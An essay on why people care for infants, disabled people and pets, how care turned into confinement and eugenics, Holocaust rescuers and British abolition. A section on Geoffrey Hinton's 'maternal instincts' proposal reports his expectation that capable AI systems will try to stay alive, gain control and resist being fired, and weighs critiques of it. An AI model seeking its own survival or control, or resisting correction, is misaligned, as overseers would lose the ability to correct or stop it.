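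## Care for infants, disabled people and pets, and care that became confinement

A newborn baby is about as weak as Hume's imaginary creatures. It can't retaliate or leave, and raising it takes its parents years of work. Most parents look after their babies anyway. Many adults also care for disabled relatives who will never return the help, or spend their savings on a sick dog. None of this would be common if power simply made people cruel.

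Some of the worst treatment of dependent people began as care. Reformers in nineteenth-century America founded institutions to rescue disabled people from jails and poorhouses, but within a few decades those institutions were confining many people for life.

### Why adults respond to babies

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features, which he called the baby schema, make people want to look after a small creature. They include a large head, a domed forehead, big low-set eyes and chubby cheeks. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024), in *Lorenz’s classic ‘baby schema’*, review the experiments that followed. In one, Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants to make their faces rounder, with bigger eyes and smaller noses and mouths. People found these faces cuter and felt more motivated to look after the babies. Brain scans have given less consistent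 results. One study found that such faces produced more activity in an area involved in reward, but two studies by another group found no difference.

The response extends well beyond people's own children. Lorenz included a Pekinese dog in his drawing of lovable heads, and a hound among the heads he thought had no such effect. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) showed children aged three to six altered faces of humans, dogs and cats. The children looked longer at the more babyish version for all three species.

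Care that depends on appearance can also be unfair. Kawaguchi and Waller cite research in which mothers of more attractive babies played with them more, while mothers of less attractive babies tended to stick to routine care. Facial signs of low weight or premature birth may also put adults off, although these babies need more help than most. In another study, premature babies whom nurses rated as attractive did better, but this could be because healthier babies look better.

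### Raising children together

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy thinks a human mother's devotion depends heavily on whether she has help. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* (Hrdy 2001) argues that humans evolved as cooperative breeders, meaning that other members of the group help a mother raise her young. Anthropologists estimate that a child needs ten to thirteen million calories before it can support itself, which is more than a foraging mother could provide alone. Among the Efé of central Africa, eighteen-week-old babies spend 60 per cent of the day with people other than their mothers. An Efé baby has fourteen caretakers on average, some of them unrelated.

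Attachment also takes time to develop. A primate mother needs about three days to learn to recognize her own baby. Hrdy thinks this is why researchers can easily get a monkey or ape to accept another mother's baby if they swap the infants early. Smell, touch and the hormones released by breastfeeding then strengthen the bond.

If mothers evolved to rely on help, they should be more likely to abandon their newborns when they don't have it. Hrdy finds this pattern in tamarins, small South American monkeys that usually have twins. In one captive colony, mothers had a 12 per cent chance of abandoning their newborns if they had older offspring to help them, and a 57 per cent chance if they had no help. Human mothers have also abandoned or killed newborns, and Hrdy says this happens in all societies where help is scarce and people have no other means of birth control.

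### The babies of eighteenth-century Paris

Of about 21,000 babies born in Paris in 1780, some 20,000 fed from a woman other than their mother. Many went to nurses in distant villages, and a large share died. Some historians concluded that the mothers didn't care. Hrdy thinks most of them were economizing, because their families needed their labour and they bought the best care they could afford:

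| What the parents did | Rough cost | Babies who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Left the baby at a foundling home | Almost nothing | 10–20% |
| Paid a village nurse for half a year, then stopped | 40 livres | About twice as many |
| Paid a village nurse for a full year | 90 livres | About 60% |
| Had a nurse live with the family | Not given | About 80% |

A craftsman earned 20 to 25 livres a month, so a year of nursing cost him about four months' wages. Richer families presumably had healthier babies to begin with, which would explain some of the difference in survival. But parents who wanted a baby dead would be unlikely to have spent so much on a nurse.

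In 1831, 24 per cent of the women who gave birth at a Paris charity hospital abandoned their babies at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then made one group of poor mothers stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days. Only 10 per cent of that group abandoned their babies. The mothers were no richer after eight days, so closeness to the baby seems to have changed what they were willing to sacrifice. Nobody knows how many of them abandoned their babies later.

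These findings suggest that parental love is strong but depends on contact with the child and on whether the parents can bear the burden of care. People sometimes deliberately prevent that contact. Hrdy quotes a visitor to a wealthy household in 1781 who found a day-old girl sucking her fingers in a room far from her mother, waiting for the nurse who would take her away.

### Care for disabled people in prehistory

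Archaeologists have found many skeletons of people who lived for years with serious disabilities. *The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of a Neanderthal child's skull from Cova Negra, a cave in Spain. The inner ear was so malformed that the child must have been very hard of hearing and often dizzy. Of the six syndromes the researchers considered, only Down syndrome matched all the malformations.

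The Neanderthal child lived to at least six. None of five prehistoric human children with Down syndrome in an earlier study lived past 16 months. A chimpanzee with the condition survived for 23 months and died after its older sister stopped helping their mother. Conde-Valverde and colleagues conclude that the Neanderthal child's mother probably had help too.

That is plausible, but it is a lot to infer from one small bone. The fossil came from a disturbed layer that nobody has dated, and the researchers identified it as Neanderthal from the shape of the ear. They also argue that people must have helped out of compassion, since a disabled child could do little to repay the help. I'm less sure of this, because the mother could have repaid the helpers, perhaps by looking after their children.

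*Caring for people with disability and human growth* summarizes 38 cases of apparent care collected by the archaeologist Lorna Tilley, dating from 1.77 million years ago to the seventeenth century. These cases show that people could care for the disabled but not how often they did, since a baby abandoned at birth is much less likely to leave a skeleton that anyone can diagnose. The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler also argued in 1991 that someone who survived with a disability may have been more capable than archaeologists assume, and that the people who fed them may have treated them badly in other ways.

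Tilley doubts that caring for the sick and disabled is a biological trait, because social learning could explain the same behaviour at least as well. She also thinks such care makes different demands from looking after a healthy infant. *Care of Infants in the Past* disputes this sharp division between the two kinds of care. If Tilley is right, someone with every human social instinct could still not care for disabled people unless a culture taught them to.

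### Pets

People are also very generous to pets. Americans spent about $150 billion on them in 2024, according to the American Pet Products Association. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 97 per cent of American pet owners called their pets part of the family, and about half said their pets were as much a part of it as any human member. Pets give company in return, but a pig could give as much company as a dog, and people treat pigs very differently.

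Yet Shelter Animals Count, which collects shelter records, estimates that American shelters also killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. Some were too sick or dangerous to save, but others were just unwanted. Shelters killed over ten million a year in the early 1970s, so people have become much better at preventing unwanted litters and finding homes.

Breeding harms even animals whose owners adore them. Pugs and French bulldogs have the flat faces and big eyes of the baby schema. Many struggle to breathe because breeders have shortened the skull without shrinking the soft tissue inside it to match. Researchers at the Royal Veterinary College in London found in 2022 that pugs were almost twice as likely as other dogs to have at least one health disorder in a year. An earlier British survey found that vets delivered more than 80 per cent of bulldog litters by caesarean. An owner may mistake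 wheezing for a charming habit of the breed and, despite loving the dog, not realise that it is suffering.

### Hinton's maternal machine

At a conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that people might survive alongside superintelligent machines. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expected capable AI systems to try to stay alive and gain control, so he doubted that people could dominate them. He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

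He has since repeated the proposal. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told an audience in Tenerife in October 2026 that people deny chickens rights because they think they are cleverer than chickens. He also compared a machine that could rewrite its own code to a mother whose baby is crying. She might want to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose her maternal instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. A machine that cared about people in this way would have the same reason to keep its instinct.

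Nobody knows how to build such a machine, although the argument is attractive. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) attempts a version for neural networks, in which no reward, however large, should make crossing a boundary set by care worthwhile for the network. Hinton calls the idea "the best I can do here, so far" in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

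#### Whose baby, and at what cost?

Mothers evolved to care for their own young, and humans would not be a machine's young. Hrdy's work partly answers this objection. If primates learn which infant is theirs through contact, and human helpers become attached to children who aren't related to them, a machine might become attached to people in a similar way. But it might also become attached to something else, just as people have parental feelings for Pekinese dogs. If many kinds of creatures could trigger its attachment, a machine might come to prefer ones that were cuter or easier to please than humans.

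Maternal care is also conditional, as the Paris records show. Hinton could reply that a machine wouldn't be hungry or exhausted, and that its designers could leave out the trade-offs that lead mothers to abandon babies. That seems fair, but the designers would then be copying only part of maternal instinct, and mothers provide no evidence about how that part would work without the rest.

#### A mother's authority

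A baby also controls its mother much less than Hinton's description suggests. Its crying can get her out of bed, but she decides what it means and how to respond. The baby has no say in where the family lives or what medicine it takes. This is usually good for babies, who would not survive long if they made those decisions.

According to TechCentral.ie, Hinton said he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". He evidently sees this as an advantage, since a superintelligent machine might not accept being fired. But people would then have no remedy if it cared for them badly. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called his proposal "the wrong way to frame it". ABC 17 News reports that she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

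Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, discusses the writer Brian Christian's observation that carers often act against someone's immediate wishes for the sake of their long-term good. For example, a parent may hold a struggling child still for a vaccination. Rousse argues that care is ethical only if it also respects autonomy, avoids domination and keeps the carer accountable.

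Children usually outgrow their parents' authority and can then complain about how it was used, but people might never outgrow the authority of a machine that was always far more capable than they were. The closest human precedent is probably how people have treated adults they judged permanently unable to run their own lives.

### Dix and Howe

In 1841 Dorothea Dix, a schoolteacher, went to teach a Sunday class at a jail near Boston and found mentally ill people locked in unheated cells. She spent the next two years visiting jails and poorhouses across Massachusetts. In her *Memorial to the Legislature of Massachusetts* (1843), she reported people confined in "cages, closets, cellars, stalls, pens", some chained, naked and beaten. She wanted the state to put them in hospitals, where doctors could treat and perhaps cure them. Over the following decades she helped persuade legislatures to found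 or enlarge more than thirty hospitals.

Samuel Gridley Howe, a physician and an ally of Dix, had already taught Laura Bridgman, a deaf and blind girl, to read and write. He thought children with intellectual disabilities could also learn far more than people supposed. In 1848 Massachusetts gave him $2,500 a year to teach ten of them. He ran the project as a boarding school and expected the pupils to go home afterwards.

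Howe saw the danger in such institutions earlier than most. In 1866, as guest speaker at the founding of a school for the blind in Batavia, New York, he called them "unnatural, undesirable, and very liable to abuse". He advised building as few as possible and keeping them small.

### How schools and hospitals became warehouses

By 1955, state mental hospitals held about 559,000 people, and in 1967 institutions for people with intellectual disabilities held nearly 195,000 more. Most of these places were founded to treat or teach people, but after several changes they mainly confined them.

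The law gave families, courts and superintendents great power over the people they were supposed to help. Illinois allowed a husband to commit his wife without the evidence of insanity it required for other people. In 1860 Elizabeth Packard's husband, a minister, used this law to commit her after she disagreed with him about religion. She spent three years in an asylum, where the superintendent could treat her insistence that she was sane as a symptom. After her release, a jury took seven minutes to find her sane, and she campaigned successfully for Illinois to give people a jury trial before committing them.

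State institutions were also short of money. Counties sent people to them partly to avoid paying for their care locally, and legislators seldom increased budgets to match. If a legislature funds 1,000 residents and 1,500 arrive, spending per resident falls by a third without anyone voting to cut it. Superintendents saved on staff and on teaching, which was easier to cut than food. Attendants with too many people to look after used locked doors and restraints.

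Residents' work also kept costs down. The historian James Trent's *Inventing the Feeble Mind* (1994) describes how the more capable residents cooked, farmed and looked after the less capable ones. A superintendent who sent his best worker home would have to hire someone to replace her. The residents most able to live outside were therefore often the most useful to the institution, which gave the people responsible for their care a motive to exploit them.

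Residents could do little about any of this. Most could not vote or leave, and staff could read their letters. Their families often lived far away or had been told by doctors to forget them. Unlike a hotel, an institution could keep getting worse without losing residents. *Structural violence and institutionalized individuals*, a study of skeletons from one historic institution, links fatal fractures to poor care there and reports that the same pattern still harms people in institutions.

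Historians disagree about how kind the asylum founders' motives were. David Rothman argued in *The Discovery of the Asylum* (1971) that Americans built asylums largely because they feared social disorder. Gerald Grob put more weight on a sincere wish to help, which overcrowding and the growing number of incurable patients defeated. The founders may well have had both motives. Dix and Howe went to a lot of trouble to find out how disabled people were living, which people rarely do if they only want someone out of sight. The legislators who wouldn't raise taxes to pay for enough staff may also have wished the residents well.

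#### Contempt at Howe's school

Howe's school grew into a large institution in Waltham, Massachusetts. In 1912 its superintendent, Walter Fernald, called the "feeble-minded" a "parasitic, predatory class". He later followed up people who had left the school, many of them against his advice, and found that a good number were working and causing no trouble. He then favoured releasing more people. His contempt seems to have been sincere, and it weakened after he checked how former residents managed outside.

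The school still took his name. Between 1946 and 1953, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fed boys there cereal containing small amounts of radioactive material to study how the body absorbs minerals. They recruited the boys into a "Science Club" with trips and treats. The letters asking their parents for consent did not mention radiation.

### Sterilization

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Many of its American supporters were progressives who also campaigned for public health and better conditions for the poor. They believed that scientific experts could prevent poverty, crime and disease, and that many of these problems were hereditary. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907.

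Virginia's sterilization law reached the Supreme Court in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Carrie Buck's foster parents had committed her to a state institution when she was seventeen, after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother already lived at the institution. The state argued that Carrie's supposed defect was hereditary, relying partly on a social worker who had looked at her baby, Vivian, and thought the child "not quite normal".

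Buck's lawyer had been on the institution's board and called no witnesses. The court ruled against her eight to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination, and said it would let the institution release people and make room for others. Buck's daughter Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died at eight.

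Holmes's opinion combines contempt, a wish to save money and what sounds like kindness, since a sterilized woman could go free. A superintendent who wanted only her freedom could have released her without the operation, though he could sincerely believe that he was doing her a favour by sterilizing her.

American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws, about 20,000 of them in California. Sweden sterilized about 63,000 between 1935 and 1975, more than 90 per cent of them women, when its population was only six to eight million. The totals aren't quite comparable, because Sweden's includes women who wanted the operation or had medical reasons for it. But officials often made sterilization a condition for leaving an institution or getting an abortion, so some of the women who signed consent forms hadn't chosen freely.

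Forced sterilization in Sweden is hard to blame on hatred or dictatorship. The government was democratic and was building one of the world's most generous welfare states. Gunnar and Alva Myrdal, who helped design that welfare state, supported sterilizing people they thought unfit to raise children. As the state paid more of the cost of raising children, some reformers felt more entitled to decide who should have them.

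### The killing of disabled people in Germany

Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 people and then began killing disabled people. In the autumn of 1939 Hitler signed an authorization for doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable. The programme became known as T4, after its Berlin office at Tiergartenstrasse 4. Institutions filled in a form with each patient's diagnosis, length of stay and ability to work. Doctors then decided who should die, usually without seeing the patient, and staff gassed the selected patients with carbon monoxide.

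By August 1941 they had killed 70,273 people, according to the programme's own records. A statistician calculated that these deaths would save over 885 million Reichsmarks in ten years. Most of the patients were neither dying nor asking to die. The killers also lied to families about the causes of death, which people proud of an act of mercy don't usually need to do. The language of mercy was mainly a cover for contempt and cost-saving, though it may have reassured some of the doctors.

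Many Germans found out anyway, because families received urns they hadn't expected or death notices that made no sense. On 3 August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon, and copies spread across the country. Hitler stopped the gassing of patients later that month. Doctors and nurses went on killing with drugs and starvation, which were easier to hide. Historians estimate that around 250,000 people were killed in total.

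Institutional care did not inevitably lead to T4. American institutions neglected disabled people terribly, but neither they nor Sweden's welfare state adopted a policy of murdering them. But German institutions had already gathered disabled people where outsiders rarely saw them, and kept the records that T4's doctors used to choose their victims.

### Willowbrook

Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, was built for about 4,000 people with intellectual disabilities and held more than 6,000 by 1965. Senator Robert Kennedy visited that year without warning and called it a "snake pit". He said the residents were living in filth, in rooms less comfortable than the cages in a zoo.

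Some of what happened at Willowbrook had a benevolent explanation. From 1956 the physician Saul Krugman deliberately infected children there with hepatitis to study it. He argued that nearly all of them would have caught it at Willowbrook anyway, that they got better care in his unit, and that the research could protect others. The research did help distinguish two kinds of hepatitis. The parents' consent is harder to defend, because at one point Willowbrook had closed to new admissions due to overcrowding but still accepted children through the hepatitis unit. Krugman's main argument, that the children would have caught hepatitis anyway, also depended on Willowbrook remaining filthy, although the state could have cleaned it up.

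Kennedy's visit brought promises and some improvement, but then the state froze hiring and staff numbers fell. In January 1972 Michael Wilkins, a doctor Willowbrook had just fired, used a key he had kept to let in the television reporter Geraldo Rivera. Viewers saw naked children lying on the floor in their own waste, with hardly anyone to look after them.

Rivera also interviewed Bernard Carabello, a 21-year-old resident with cerebral palsy. Doctors had wrongly diagnosed him as intellectually disabled when he was three, and he had lived at Willowbrook for eighteen years. He could explain what was wrong with the place once somebody asked him.

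### What emptied the institutions

Exposing bad conditions seldom led to lasting reform on its own. Dix shocked legislators in 1843, and *Life* magazine published photographs of naked patients in bare wards in 1946. Each scandal brought some reform, but public attention then faded, and the residents had no way to make anyone keep the promises of reform.

Lawsuits continued after public attention faded. Two months after Rivera's broadcast, parents and advocates sued New York over Willowbrook. In 1975 the state accepted a court-supervised agreement to move nearly all the residents into smaller homes, and Willowbrook closed in 1987. In Alabama, the state laid off hospital staff to save money, and the resulting case led a federal judge to rule that patients held against their will had a right to treatment. Another federal court ruled in 1973 that institutions had to pay residents for their work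 under minimum-wage law, which removed a reason to keep the most capable ones.

States also emptied the institutions partly to save money. Under Medicaid, the health programme for poor people that began in 1965, the federal government helped pay for many patients in nursing homes but not for most adults in mental hospitals. New drugs made it easier to move patients out. Some former patients gained a freer life, while others ended up in bad nursing homes, on the street or in jail. Cost-cutting helped make much of what replaced the institutions terrible, as it had the institutions themselves.

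Disabled people's own organizations asked for control over their care rather than kinder supervision. In 1972 Ed Roberts, who had been paralysed by polio, and other disabled activists founded a centre in Berkeley, California, run by disabled people. It helped them hire attendants, whom they could also fire. People with intellectual disabilities formed their own group, People First, in Oregon in 1974. Carabello later helped found a similar organization in New York.

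In April 1977 more than a hundred disabled people occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, some of them at risk without their usual medical equipment. They wanted the government to start enforcing a 1973 law against discrimination, and they won. Congress passed the much broader Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990.

Lois Curtis and Elaine Wilson used that act to sue Georgia. Both had remained in a state hospital after the professionals treating them agreed that they could live elsewhere with support. Curtis had asked for years to leave, but it took a lawsuit to get her out. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled in *Olmstead v. L.C.* that keeping people in institutions unnecessarily could be discrimination.

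## People who rescued Jews during the Holocaust

People who hid Jews in German-occupied Europe often had neither the law nor their neighbours on their side, unlike most people who look after a baby or a disabled relative. In Eastern Europe, according to Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, the Germans executed people who sheltered Jews, along with the rescuers' whole families. The Jews in hiding had usually lost their homes and livelihoods, so they could offer their rescuers little in return, and they could not have punished anyone for turning them away.

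### How many people helped

The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Yad Vashem gives the title Righteous Among the Nations to non-Jews who risked their lives to save Jews during the Holocaust. By 1 January 2024 it had honoured 28,707 people from 51 countries, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Righteous Among the Nations*. Echoes & Reflections' *Yad Vashem Criteria for "Righteous Among the Nations"* (2026) lists 7,318 from Poland, 6,137 from the Netherlands, 4,303 from France and 666 from Germany.

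The true number of rescuers is certainly higher than the number Yad Vashem has recognised. Its *Names and Numbers of Righteous Among the Nations* explains that most awards followed a request from a survivor. If the Germans caught both the rescuer and the Jew, there may have been nobody left to make a request. Some survivors found the past too painful to revisit, and others lived under communist governments and couldn't apply. In Berlin, 5,000 to 7,000 Jews went into hiding and only about a quarter survived, so many of the Germans who helped them remain unknown. Denmark has only 22 names on the list because its resistance, which helped most of the country's Jews escape to Sweden, asked Yad Vashem to honour it as a group.

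Yad Vashem also leaves out people who demanded payment or took in children in order to adopt or convert them. These exclusions lower the count further but make it a better measure of altruism.

Estimates of the total vary widely. Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005), in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*, cite one of 100,000 rescuers by Mordecai Paldiel, who ran Yad Vashem's programme for the Righteous. The *Fact Sheet on Holocaust Rescue* puts the number of helpers at between 500,000 and a million. If one takes 300 million as a round figure for the population under Germany and its allies, the shares are:

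| Count | People | Share of 300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Honoured by Yad Vashem | 28,707 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Paldiel's estimate | 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Highest estimate | 1,000,000 | 1 in 300 |

Even by the highest estimate, rescuers were "the very rare exception", as Uriya Shavit of Tel Aviv University puts it in The Media Line's *TAU Report Finds Global Holocaust Commemoration Shifting Toward Stories of Rescuers*.

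The national figures are a poor measure of kindness. Yad Vashem has honoured about one in 1,500 Dutch people and one in 3,300 ethnic Poles, but Poles who hid Jews risked much harsher punishment, and survivors in communist Poland found it harder to apply to have their rescuers honoured. The figures are also shares of whole populations, including small children and people who never met a Jew in hiding. Few people helped, but the figures don't measure how many would have helped if they had had the chance.

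### The altruistic personality

Samuel Oliner survived the war as a boy in Poland with the help of a Catholic woman, and later became a sociologist. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he and Pearl Oliner, who taught education, studied how people like her differed from their neighbours. They and their colleagues interviewed 406 rescuers whose actions Yad Vashem had verified, 126 people who had not rescued anyone, and 150 survivors. They matched the rescuers and nonrescuers by age, sex, education and where they had lived during the war.

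The interviews covered people's childhoods, friendships and wartime experiences, and included standard questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility. Rescuers felt more responsible for other people and were more affected by others' pain. According to the Kirkus review of *The Altruistic Personality*, they tended to come from close-knit families and to have parents who taught them a duty to help.

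The Oliners called the rescuers' outlook "extensivity", meaning a readiness to take on commitments and responsibilities towards people outside one's own group. Someone can be devoted to family and country without having it. Einolf (2010) suggests that such a trait might matter because the pleasant feeling of helping may be enough to explain small favours but hardly explains risking one's life.

Extensivity correctly sorted 73.1 per cent of the Oliners' sample into rescuers and nonrescuers. If that figure covers everyone in both groups, it is lower than the 76 per cent that would have been correct if everyone had been called a rescuer. Extensivity also combined several factors, including friendships with Jews. These friendships may be a sign of tolerance, but they also gave Jews in danger someone to ask for help, so this part of the measure doesn't separate character from opportunity.

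### Testing people decades later

The Oliners interviewed people some forty years after the war. By then rescuers had had decades to think about what they had done, and Yad Vashem had given them medals for it. They might have remembered their parents as more principled than their parents really were, because that would help explain their own conduct. Rescue may also have changed them, since keeping a family alive in the attic for two years could easily make someone more confident and compassionate.

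Midlarsky and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems. In 1991 they interviewed 80 rescuers whom nobody had previously honoured or interviewed, after asking survivors for names. They compared them with 73 bystanders, most of whom had lived on the same street as the rescuers, and 43 people who had left Europe before the war. All of them now lived in the United States or Canada. Interviewers said they were studying the well-being of older immigrants, and didn't mention the war until everyone had answered the personality questions. These are some of the average scores:

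| | Rescuers | Bystanders | Prewar emigrants | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 32.5 | 23.5 | 25.6 | 35 |
| Social responsibility | 34.3 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 40 |
| Willingness to take risks | 25.4 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 35 |
| Independence | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 14 |
| Tolerance | 31.0 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 45 |

The strongest predictor was how people reasoned about four stories in which helping someone conflicted with the main character's wishes. Rescuers were much more likely to appeal to their own principles than to rules, rewards or other people's opinions.

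These large differences are hard to explain by circumstance alone, because the bystanders lived so close by. But we can't tell from the emigrants whether the rescuers were already like this before the war. If rescuing people had made the rescuers more caring, the emigrants would still have resembled the bystanders, because neither group had rescued anyone.

The seven personality measures together correctly classified 84.2 per cent of the rescuers and 99.1 per cent of everyone else. They would be less reliable for picking out rescuers in advance, because rescuers made up about 40 per cent of this sample but less than half of 1 per cent of the population. If 100,000 people were tested and 500 of them would become rescuers, the test would correctly identify about 420 of the 500, but it would also misidentify about 900 other people as rescuers. About two thirds of the people identified would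 not rescue anyone, even if nobody's personality had changed since the war.

Upbringing didn't always predict who would rescue Jews, either. Midlarsky and colleagues describe Manya, the 11-year-old daughter of antisemitic parents, who told a young Jewish man to hide in the cellar of an abandoned building near her home. She brought him food for two years, and he left partly because he realized she was often giving him her own food.

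### The importance of being asked

Federico Varese and Meir Yaish thought researchers had paid too little attention to opportunity. In *The importance of being asked* (2000) they reanalysed interviews with rescuers and nonrescuers and found that a direct request made people much more likely to help. An earlier version, *Altruism*, explains why a request could matter so much. Many people who were willing to help didn't know how to start, and had to worry about helping the wrong person, such as an informer. A request from a friend, or from a stranger a friend had sent, solved both problems.

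On this view, many people may have been willing to help but were never asked. Varese and Yaish also found that few of the people who were asked refused. They cautioned that Jews in hiding had every reason to choose carefully and probably went to people who had already shown some sign of being willing, so the low refusal rate may not mean that most people would have agreed.

The refusals are also easy to miss because the interviews included far more rescuers than a random sample would. Suppose fugitives in a district of 100,000 people ask 600 residents for help, and half refuse. A researcher who interviews all 300 helpers and a random 100 of the other residents will probably not meet anyone who refused. People who refused may also prefer not to mention it. Neither problem changes the fact that most rescuers needed someone to ask them, which the psychologist Eva Fogelman also observed in *The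 Rescuer Self*.

Varese and Yaish begin *Resolute Heroes* (2005) with a case in which character and opportunity are hard to separate. Jean Kowalyk, a seamstress in a Ukrainian village, watched the Germans mistreat forced labourers there day after day and felt, because of her religion, that it was wrong. Later Solomon Berger, a Jewish doctor her family knew, knelt at her door and begged for help. She hid him and several others. She hadn't hidden anyone before he asked, but many people without her convictions would have refused.

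### Minority churches in the Netherlands

The political scientist Robert Braun compared places rather than rescuers' personalities. Almelo and Borne, two towns in the eastern Netherlands, had similar textile industries and sizable Jewish communities, and the Germans carried out similar round-ups in both. Yet Jews in one town were much more likely to escape than Jews in the other.

Braun argued that local religious minorities were more likely to rescue Jews. Using records of the locations of Dutch Jews and churches, he found that Jews in mostly Protestant areas were more likely to escape deportation if they lived near a Catholic church. In mostly Catholic areas, the same was true of Jews who lived near a Protestant church. He reasoned that minorities could more easily imagine being the next target. Their members also knew and trusted one another, so they could organize in secret and share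 the work, as small religious groups had done in the campaign against slavery.

Catholics and Protestants both did more to rescue Jews where they were outnumbered, which counts against explaining rescue by the teachings of any one church. This pattern also makes personality look less important, since there is no obvious reason for Catholics in Protestant towns to be naturally kinder than Catholics elsewhere. But maps of who escaped don't show who hid them, and even in a helpful congregation some members must have done much more than others.

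The historian Mary Fulbrook (2026) argued in a lecture that local power structures and people's sense of community shaped how non-Jews responded to persecution, and so affected Jews' chances of survival.

### Rescuers who felt they had no choice

Many rescuers didn't think they had done anything that needed explaining. Maria N., who sheltered 30 Jews in her home in Poland, said she was always afraid but that "there was no choice but to do the only decent thing". The political scientist Kristen Monroe heard similar answers when she interviewed rescuers for *The Heart of Altruism* (1996). She concluded that rescuers saw themselves as part of a common humanity, and that this sense of who they were, rather than a weighing of costs and benefits, left them unable to turn someone away.

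The claim that rescuers felt they had no choice is believable, and it may explain why they so often refused to call themselves heroes. It is less useful for predicting who would help, because most people in the same position evidently did have a choice, and researchers can learn that someone felt otherwise only by asking afterwards. People who took part in the killing also often claimed that they had no choice.

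Fogelman's rescuers sound more calculating. They were unlikely to offer help unless they thought it had a good chance of working, and she says they asked themselves, "Can I live with myself if I say no?" These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a rescuer might feel unable to refuse and still think hard about whether the cellar or the barn was safer.

Many rescuers also hadn't agreed to the full risk at first. Yad Vashem describes people who offered a bed for a night or two during a round-up and ended up hiding someone for years. *The Rescuer Self* calls this an "upward curve of risk", which might start with smuggling food into a ghetto. By the time the danger was greatest, the fugitive was no longer a stranger. The rescuer had usually already broken the law, so sending the fugitive away wouldn't have made the household safe, particularly if the police then caught and questioned the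 fugitive.

### Rescuers and everyone else

Opportunity probably explains more about where and when people helped, while character explains more about why one neighbour helped and another didn't. Neither is enough to identify a rescuer in advance. Kowalyk had the chance to help because Berger came to her door, and many people in Midlarsky's study who never helped had lived next door to people who did.

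Rescuers show that some people will risk death for someone who can't repay them. A wish for other people's approval can't easily explain this, because rescuers had to keep their work secret and often had hostile neighbours. Some may have hoped to please God or live up to their parents' standards. If so, they had internalized those standards enough to follow them even when the people around them rewarded the opposite.

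Most people in occupied Europe did not rescue anyone. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Rescue* says that most Europeans were indifferent, and many surely were. But people who cared and were too frightened to help, or whom nobody asked, would also have left no record of rescue. The rarity of rescue is good evidence that most people won't put their families in mortal danger for a stranger, but weaker evidence about what they would do if helping were less dangerous. In Denmark, where the occupation was milder and Sweden was a short boat trip away, a great many people helped, though some of the fishermen charged for the crossing.

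The state persecuting Jews also threatened their rescuers, who had no power over it. But rescuers had enormous power over the people they hid. A helper could demand money, work or sex, and the person in hiding could not complain to the police. Yad Vashem's list of rescuers is of little use in estimating how often helpers abused this power, because its rules exclude many who did.

Nechama Tec's 1986 study of Poland is more informative because it included Jews who had survived in various ways. Over 80 per cent of the more than 300 survivors in it had received altruistic help, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rescuers, Holocaust*. But fugitives whose hosts threw them out when their money ran out were less likely to survive to take part.

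Midlarsky and colleagues found a milder problem when they asked survivors to name the people who had saved them. Some survivors had never nominated their rescuers for an award because they didn't like them.

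## The abolition of slavery and the widening of moral concern

The British campaign against slavery lasted half a century and changed the law. It was public, whereas people who hid Jews acted in secret and could save only a few others at a time. No foreign power forced Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807, when Britain was the leading slave-trading country, or to vote in 1833 to free more than 800,000 people in the colonies.

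Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape write in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons believed slavery violated a right to liberty that all men shared. Yet hardly anyone campaigned against the slave trade until the 1780s. These Britons resembled the Americans who tell pollsters that the food industry makes them uncomfortable but still buy its meat.

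### Petitions, sugar and the ban of 1807

In 1787 a committee in London began to coordinate local groups opposed to the slave trade. They published accounts of conditions on slave ships and sent Parliament petitions on a scale it had never seen. Kaufmann and Pape give these figures for some of the largest campaigns:

| Year | Petitions | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 | probably over 60,000 |
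| 1791–92 | 519 | about 390,000 |
| 1814 | not given | 750,000 |
| 1833 | 5,020 | nearly 1.5 million |

The early totals are uncertain, but UK Parliament's *The history of petitions* puts the number of signatures for 1788 at over 100,000. One petition from Manchester had 10,639 names, more than a fifth of the town's population, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. Most signers could not vote. In May 1833 abolitionists presented a petition signed by 179,000 women, as The Liberator's *Anti-Slavery Petitions in England* reported that summer.

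Signing a petition takes very little effort, and some people must have signed because their neighbours did. But 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament in 1789 to abolish the slave trade even though they expected to sell less in Africa as a result.

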